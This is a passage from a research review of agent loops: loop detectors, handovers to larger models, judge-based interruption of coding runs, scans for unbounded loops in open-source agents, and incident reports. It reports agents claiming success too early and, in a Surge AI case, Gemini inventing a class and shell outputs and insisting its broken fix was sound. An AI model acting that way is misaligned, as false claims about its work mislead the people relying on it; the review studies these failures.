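| Jev, with the larger model taking over | 94.8% | 97% | 83% |
| Larger model throughout | 94.0% | 98% | 92% |

Blocking repeats helped here, unlike on CodeGym, probably because Jev had to take a different action from the list, whereas Qwen3-8B could use its next turn to propose another repeat. But blocking alone still left many tasks unsolved. On MapReader, the two blocking methods reduced the number of actions Jev took beyond the repetition limit from 5,462 to 42 and 37. The handover reduced it only to 282, but solved 97 of 100 tasks, compared with 62 for blocking.

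The timing of the help also seems to matter. With another larger model, GLM-5.3, the researchers compared handing over control when the agent looped with handing it over at random. On MapReader, the larger model took about 4.6 actions per task either way, but the agent solved 99% of tasks with loop-triggered handovers and 74% with random ones. In the cooking game, it solved 86% and 75%. Random handovers lasted one step, while loop-triggered ones lasted up to two, so the longer handovers may explain some of the difference.

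Since the larger model did about as well or better on its own, the main reason to use Jev is to save money and time. Across seven larger models, the combined system cost on average 31% to 71% less than the larger model alone, depending on the game. It also solved fewer tasks in the cooking game, where GPT-6-Astra solved all 100 tasks alone but 83 with Jev. In each of the 17 failures, Jev took an irreversible action, such as ruining an ingredient, and a loop detector can't prevent a mistake that an agent makes only once.

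In *CANDID*, Lee and Choi (2026) tested a way to get a small model out of loops when no second model is available, by having it choose among several of its own suggestions. They used 361 desktop tasks. A rule first checks whether the proposed action would be the third similar one within a short window, or whether the model is repeating a short cycle of different actions. Clicks within 80 pixels of each other count as similar. If the rule finds either pattern, the same model looks at the recent steps and the screen to confirm that it is stuck. The system then samples four possible actions, discards any that match the loop or end the task, and lets the model choose from the rest.

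The loop-breaking mechanism raised Qwen3-VL-8B's success rate from 32.8% to 34.8% over five trials with a limit of 50 steps, or about seven more tasks out of 361. The gain was the same size with a limit of 100 steps. Lee and Choi report larger gains of up to 4.5 points for two other models, but those gains involved a second mechanism that stops an agent from declaring success too early. OpenCUA-7B, which gained the most, used only that second mechanism, so its improvement doesn't show that breaking loops helps.

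Written warnings often did not change what the agent did. When Lee and Choi told Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B that it was in a loop and should change its approach, it still repeated the exact action in 61.5% of cases, and its overall success rate rose only from 35.3% to 37.0%. On CodeGym, Qwen3-8B solved 23.7% of tasks when reminded that it was stuck and 25.1% without the reminder.

The models could usually generate alternatives to the action they were repeating. In the loops that triggered an intervention on Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, all four sampled actions were different in 47.7% of cases and identical in only 8.4%. This measure tends to overstate variety, because the prompt had already told the model to try something else and two clicks in slightly different places could count as different. In 83.9% of cases, all four actions were of the same type.

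Breaking a loop can also lead to a different failure. With loop recovery alone, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B got stuck less often but claimed success too early more often. Lee and Choi got their best result by using both mechanisms. Chen and colleagues' trained model also submitted answers sooner. Researchers who measure only the loop rate could therefore mistake a shift from looping to stopping too early for an improvement.

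### Interrupting coding runs

Coding agents are harder to interrupt safely, because successful runs often contain the same error several times. *TokenEconomizer* examined 60 runs of Claude Code with Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench tasks. It treated two failing outputs as the same error if their first error lines matched after numbers, memory addresses and file paths were removed. The same error appeared more than once in 45 runs, of which 36 succeeded and 9 failed. Flagging every run with a repeated error would have caught 90% of the failures, but only 20% of the flagged runs would have been failures, compared with 17% if runs were flagged at random.

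TokenEconomizer therefore uses repeated errors only to decide when to consult a judge model. A rule checks for repeated signatures, a high density of errors or an unusually long run. For the last of these, it calculates a budget from earlier successful runs in the same code repository:

B = 1.25 × Q₉₀

Q₉₀ is the number of turns within which 90% of those runs finished. If the rule fires, the judge reads a summary of the recent actions. If the judge is confident that the agent is stuck, the system sends the agent a short message describing the loop and suggesting another approach. The system stops the run only if the pattern returns and the judge again finds the agent stuck. The one exception is that, at 2.5 times the budget, the system stops a run without using the judge if the agent has edited heavily, produced many errors and repeated earlier ones.

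In one example, Claude Code edited the same file 11 times without running a test. After TokenEconomizer's message, it read the existing tests, ran them and finished in 31 turns. Without TokenEconomizer, the agent still solved the task, but in 42 turns and with 18 edits, so the message seems to have saved some work.

The full system also removes unused tools and gives the agent notes about the repository, so its overall savings of 18% to 31% come mostly from sources other than the loop guard. The researchers tested the loop guard separately with Claude Code on 277 SWE-bench tasks, running each task three times.

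| Model | Change in cost | Tasks solved without the guard | Tasks solved with the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | −7.1% | 74.7% | 76.2% |
| Opus 4.8 | −5.4% | 74.0% | 72.6% |

The guard saved a little money with both models. Out of 277 tasks, Sonnet 5 solved about four more with the guard, and Opus 4.8 solved about four fewer. The rise for Sonnet 5 is about as large as the normal variation between its runs. The drop for Opus 4.8 is somewhat larger than its normal variation, so the guard may have done some harm there.

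The paper doesn't give the number of stopped runs that would have recovered. On average, the guard stopped the agent on about 8 to 10 of the 277 tasks and redirected it on about 26 to 29. Wrongful stops could therefore explain the whole loss of four tasks with Opus 4.8, but the redirections could also have led some agents away from a correct fix. Researchers could measure this by saving a copy of each interrupted run and letting it continue, much as Shen and colleagues restarted failed runs.

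Stopping runs did more harm on CodeGym. Chen and colleagues ended every run in which a detector flagged the agent as stuck, without using a judge or giving a warning first. The share of tasks solved fell from 25.1% to 21.7%, a loss of about one in seven of the tasks the agent would normally have solved, although the 21.7% figure comes from a single set of runs. Average cost fell by only about 10%.

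An intervention that doesn't end the run can also come too early. When Lee and Choi set their rule to fire after two similar actions instead of three, Qwen3-VL-8B's success rate fell to 33.0%, almost the same as with no intervention. They suggest that the stricter rule interrupted legitimate repetition. Waiting for four or five similar actions made no difference. They have no direct count of wrongful interruptions. In the runs with Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, the system changed the agent's action at least once in 174 tasks, of which 26 succeeded, but it is unknown how many of the other 148 would have succeeded without intervention.

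Early intervention was less risky in the text games. On a small set of 60 tasks, handing over to the larger model when Jev first proposed repeating an action in the same state gave the same success rate as waiting until it proposed the action a third time, but used about 20% more requests. A mistaken alarm there gave a more capable model control for two steps, whereas in CANDID it made the original model abandon an action that might have been correct. The right sensitivity for a loop detector therefore depends on what the system does after an alarm.

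### Revising a wrong diagnosis

None of these interventions deals directly with an agent that keeps investigating the wrong cause using different commands. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that makes the agent reconsider earlier conclusions. The system uses a map of a cloud system's components and their connections. An ordinary program chooses which component to examine next, and a language model receives only that component's evidence. The model labels the component as healthy, the origin of the fault, a symptom of a fault elsewhere, or undecided. If a label changes, the program has the model examine the neighbouring components again.

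The paper's example is a shop whose database runs out of memory during a flash sale. The model first labels the database as the origin because its log contains a clear memory error. On a second visit, it sees that requests to the database have risen by 30%, so it changes the label to "symptom" and passes this on. The other services then re-examine their own traffic in turn until the model traces the rise to the flash sale. An agent that stopped at the first explanation would have restarted the database, which would soon have run out of memory again.

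Jha and colleagues compared the system with a ReAct agent on 35 ITBench outages, with three runs each. The ReAct agent had access to more tools. They also tested the system without the messages between its components, which leaves only the organised search. The table gives the share of true root causes that each agent found in a majority of its runs.

| Model | ReAct | Organised search only | With messages and revision |
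|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 11.4% | 82.9% | 88.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 5.7% | 74.3% | 88.6% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.6% | 77.1% | 88.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.3% | 85.7% | 94.3% |

The full system did much better than ReAct, mostly because of the organised search. With GPT-5.1, the search added about 71 percentage points and the messages about 6. There were only 35 outages, so the gain from the messages amounts to two to five outages for the models in the table. GPT-OSS 20B, a weaker model, gained more from the messages, rising from 40.0% to about 66%.

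The test doesn't isolate the effect of revising a hypothesis, because removing the messages also makes the model re-examine fewer components. In the flash-sale example, the second visit brought in traffic data the model hadn't seen on the first. Some of the gain could therefore come from seeing more evidence or from rereading the same evidence. A fairer comparison would have the model re-examine the same components with the same data, but without telling it what had changed elsewhere.

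Another experiment gives more direct evidence that early conclusions can persist. Jha and colleagues reordered the ReAct agents' investigations to run from the symptoms towards the cause, without adding any information. This improved the majority results by 14% to 70%, depending on the model, perhaps because the agents had been holding on to early mistakes. But the researchers needed to know the true cause to choose the order, and the order itself may have given the agents a hint.

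Most of the ReAct agents' failures occurred because the agents never retrieved important evidence, in some cases because they hadn't followed a connection to the faulty component. They rarely ignored such evidence once it was in their prompt. These retrieval failures fit the small contribution of the messages, since an agent can't revise its diagnosis using evidence it hasn't seen.

The ReAct agent did worse with all three models when Jha and colleagues wrote the whole procedure into its prompt. With those instructions, GPT-5.1 found only 2.9% of the root causes in a majority of runs, and Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2 found none. The researchers think the models couldn't keep track of the search and reason about the fault at the same time.

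Revision can itself loop if two components keep changing each other's labels. To prevent this, the program marks a component as undecided once its label has changed too many times, and it limits the total number of visits. These limits guarantee that the investigation ends, but they could cut off a revision that was about to reach the right answer.

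## Loops in released agent software and reported cases

Some released agents lack such limits. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the source code of 6,549 open-source agent projects for loops that could call a model or a tool indefinitely. They confirmed 68 such loops in 47 projects. They did not run the agents, so the study does not show whether any of them got stuck in practice.

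### Searching source code for missing limits

The researchers' program, IAL-Scan, works in four stages:

1. **Reading the code.** It goes through a project's Python files and records every loop, retry, model call, tool call and stopping condition in a common format. Many projects use a framework (a ready-made library for building agents), which can call a tool without any visible call in the developer's own code. IAL-Scan therefore has built-in descriptions of how eight frameworks behave.
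2. **Finding cycles.** It joins the records into a graph and looks for paths that lead from a model or tool call back to the same call.
3. **Checking the limits.** It tests whether a limit, such as a maximum number of turns or a timeout, covers the whole cycle. A limit on an inner loop doesn't count if an outer loop can restart it. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count either, because the model may never produce that output.
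4. **Filtering.** GPT-5.5 reads extracts of the code and removes likely false alarms.

The first three stages left 340 candidates in 264 projects, and GPT-5.5 reduced these to 74. Two of the researchers then read the code for each and confirmed 68, a precision of 91.9%. The other six had a working limit in a place that IAL-Scan missed, such as a default setting.

About 0.7% of the projects had a confirmed loop, and the true share is probably higher. When Hou and colleagues compared IAL-Scan with two simpler methods, Codex reading a whole project and GPT-5.5 reading one file at a time, they found seven loops that IAL-Scan had missed. But they compared the methods only on the 264 projects where IAL-Scan had found a candidate, so they didn't look for missed loops in the other 6,285. The filter's results also vary somewhat between runs, and two repeat runs kept only 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed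 loops.

The paper lists high costs as an impact of 65 of the 68 loops. These are potential costs, as the researchers didn't measure actual spending.

### Permitted loops and chosen loops

Hou and colleagues study loops that the program permits. In the LiteRAG project, for example, the code asks a model for a plan and tries to parse the reply. If parsing fails, the code discards the error and asks again, with no limit on attempts. The loop continues until the model returns a plan the code can parse, without the model ever deciding to repeat anything.

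In another project, bisheng, the code calls the model again whenever the model's reply includes a web search request, with no limit on the number of calls. The loop continues as long as the model keeps requesting searches, so a fix to either the model or the code would end it.

A model can also repeat itself even when the program soundly limits its loops, as the agent without `sudo` did when it resent a failed command. Hou and colleagues exclude loops that exist only because the model makes no progress, because those loops aren't visible in the source code.

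| | Model finishes or changes course | Model keeps repeating itself |
|---|---|---|
| **Program has a working limit** | Normal run | The run can waste its whole budget, then ends |
| **Program has no working limit** | Normal run, and the flaw goes unnoticed | The run continues until a person or an outside limit stops it |

A limit therefore caps the cost of a loop but doesn't prevent it. An agent without a limit may run for months without harm, then become expensive when a developer switches to a model that formats its replies differently.

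The program can also make each repetition more expensive by lengthening the conversation. In a sample assistant published by NVIDIA, when the model returns an empty reply, the code adds an instruction to respond with real output and calls the model again.

### Limits and repetition checks in coding agents

Rombaut's April 2026 survey of 13 scaffolds shows that developers place limits at different levels. AutoCodeRover allows 15 rounds of searching and, in each round, up to five attempts to convert the model's request into a valid tool call. Prometheus, which moves through a fixed graph of stages, allows 30 steps in its main bug-fixing graph and 150 in the one that reproduces the bug. The minimal agent mini-SWE-agent limits its runs but cannot shorten its history, so it crashes if the conversation exceeds the model's maximum input. Rombaut did not compare checks for repetition, and left out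 Claude Code because Anthropic hadn't published its source code.

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares limits and repetition checks in eleven agents. The comparison uses July 2026 versions for most agents, but for Claude Code it uses a copy of the source that became public in March. The table covers nine of the eleven. OpenHands has the stuck detector described earlier.

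| Agent | Limit on the run | Check for repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | 100 turns by default | Stops after five identical calls; a model checks longer runs |
| Hermes | 90 iterations by default | Warns after two identical failures; a hard stop after eight is off by default |
| OpenCode | None by default | Asks the user after three identical calls in a row |
| mini-SWE-agent | Steps, cost and time | Stops after several malformed replies in a row |
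| Mistral Vibe | Turns, cost and tokens | None |
| Aider | Three rounds of automatic repair | None |
| Codex | None listed | None |
| Claude Code | None listed | None |
| Pi | None | None |

Pi's developers deliberately left out both kinds of protection. OpenCode leaves the decision to the user, who is more likely to know whether the repetition is intentional. This helps little when the agent is running overnight with nobody watching.

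"None" means that the researchers found no such feature, but they may have missed some. For OpenClaw, the eleventh agent, they list only a rate limit, although its documentation describes optional loop rules. An agent without a check does not necessarily loop more. In TraceProbe's runs with Opus 4.6, Claude Code reread the same file much less often than OpenCode did, even though, of the two, only OpenCode has a repetition check.

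Developers sometimes add a loop check because a step limit takes effect too late. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent that kept trying to read a file that didn't exist. The existing limits were too coarse to catch this, so the developers added a rule that compares each call with the 20 most recent ones and triggers within three repetitions. Polling can also trigger it, as with other rules that ignore results.

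### Three models on one task

None of these checks would reliably catch an agent that keeps acting on a false belief while trying different commands. Surge AI describes such a run. The company had Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 attempt the SWE-bench tasks using only a command shell, and professional programmers read the failed runs. In the task it chose to write about, the Python astronomy library Astropy ignored the user's number format when saving a table as HTML. The correct fix adds two lines.

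Gemini found the right file and printed it. The file was too long, so the terminal showed only the beginning and the end, with a warning that the middle was missing. Gemini then wrote that the HTML writer inherited from a class called `BaseWriter`, which it had made up. Over the next few turns it invented a method of this class and wrote code for it, in which a real method, `get_str_vals`, received a column of the table and returned formatted text. Gemini planned to fix the bug by calling `get_str_vals` the same way.

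Gemini needed a line number to make the edit. It wrote out shell commands and made-up results in its reasoning, which put the line at 365, then 364, then 362. The line was at 440. After an error, Gemini ran a real search, found the right place and wrote that it had misunderstood the file, but it didn't reconsider the fix.

When it tested the fix, Python returned this error:

`TypeError: get_str_vals() takes 1 positional argument but 2 were given`

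Gemini should have changed course after this output. Python counts the object that a method belongs to as its first argument, so the error meant that `get_str_vals` could not accept a column. The code Gemini had invented was therefore wrong, and so was the fix based on it. The earlier warning about missing text was a reason to read the rest of the file, but it didn't contradict the invented code. Persistence with this fix therefore starts at the `TypeError` under the definition used here.

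Gemini briefly raised the possibility that it had misidentified the object, but it never went back to investigate the code thoroughly and instead patched one error after another. Towards the end, most of its attempts failed because of wrong indentation. It tried several ways of editing the file and repeatedly wrote that the logic of its fix was sound. It gave up after 39 turns and 693 changed lines.

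A rule that detects repeated errors might have caught the indentation problem, but Gemini had already identified it, and correcting the indentation would only have put a wrong fix in place. A useful warning would have had to mention the `TypeError` from many turns earlier.

Claude Sonnet 4 also assumed class relationships that didn't exist. When its code produced errors, it investigated again and found the correct fix. GPT-5 noticed that part of the file was missing, went back to read it and solved the task on its first attempt.

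Surge AI, which sells data services to AI developers, argues in its article that better training can teach models to handle uncertainty. It also chose the case, which it calls extreme. One task can't show which of the three models persists most, and all three are now old. The comparison between Gemini and Claude is still informative because both started from a false premise but responded differently when an error contradicted it.

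### Incidents in everyday use

Public incident reports sometimes reveal causes of repetition that a benchmark would be unlikely to trigger. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change made on March 26, 2026, that was meant to delete the model's older reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, Claude Code deleted it on every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier edits and tool calls, and users complained that it was forgetful and repetitive.

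The DeLoop experiment on forgetting makes this explanation plausible, although it removed the record of a call, not the reasoning behind it. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. It believes the bug also made users reach their usage limits sooner, and it reset the limits for all subscribers. The report doesn't give the number of affected sessions or the cost. Anthropic's tests did not reproduce the problem at first. Benchmark runs would probably have missed it too, because they don't normally pause for an hour.

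Sometimes the scaffold repeats a failing action without any decision by the model. When Claude Code requests a summary of a long conversation, the request can be too long and fail. The blog post *claude code context management* reports a comment in the program's source code about a March 10, 2026 analysis, which found 1,279 sessions with at least 50 failed summaries in a row, including one with 3,272. These failures wasted about 250,000 calls a day. Claude Code now stops trying to summarise a session after three consecutive failures. The figures are second-hand, but they show how many calls a retry cap can save.

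A third incident is harder to interpret. In *GPT-5.6*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a Codex user analysed their own computer's logs from late July 2026. The user's sessions had made about 25,660 calls while waiting for images, without completing any, and had used up the whole allowance. One session started 76 times in 29 hours. On July 29, Codex also summarised its conversations 399 times, in some sessions 13 or 14 times within a minute.

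The user suspects that the Codex program was stuck in a cycle of restarts, which would mean the loop came from the software rather than the model. The logs fit that explanation, but OpenAI had not replied on the forum page. The user also withdrew an early claim about 9.31 billion billed tokens, because 97.9% of them were cached text that the program had sent again. The post does not give the cost.

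All three incidents involve coding agents. Comparable first-hand reports about operations agents are hard to find.

### How often it happens

A reported case can show that a failure occurs and sometimes what caused it, but not how often it happens, because users rarely write about sessions that went well. Issue trackers have the same limitation. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (Zhang, Uddin and Dai, 2026) analysed more than 3,800 public bug reports about Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI and found that over 67% concerned functionality. Counting the loops in these reports would show what share of bug reports involve loops, but not what share of sessions do.

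Collections of ordinary sessions are more useful for this. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a language model rated how successful real users' coding sessions were, and 87.5% scored 50 or higher. The researchers read the 50 lowest-scoring sessions and found that the most common problems were users interrupting the agent before it produced anything useful and the agent doing unrelated work. Loops weren't among the most common problems, but they may have caused some of the interruptions, since a user who sees an agent repeating itself is likely to stop it.

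Companies that run agents can count loops across all their sessions, as *Wink* does for programmers at Meta. A judge model flagged loops in 2,232 of about 42,800 runs over five weeks, or 5.21%. Signs of a loop included three or more similar calls in a row and repeated edits to the same file. The researchers required at least 80% of the judge's flags to be right. If exactly 80% were, the judge correctly identified loops in about 4.2% of runs, and any runs with loops it missed would add to that.

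The judge found loops in 2.18% of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.59% of runs with Claude Opus 4.5. Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, but the programmers may have given Opus harder tasks.

Vendors could also use their logs to check whether loops became more or less common after a software update, and how often users interrupted an agent that was repeating itself. The analysis of Claude Code's failed summaries used such data to measure a fault that individual users could see only in their own sessions. But everyday sessions have no hidden tests to check whether the final code was correct, so a vendor would have to judge whether the repetition did any harm from indirect signs, such as whether the user kept the agent's changes.
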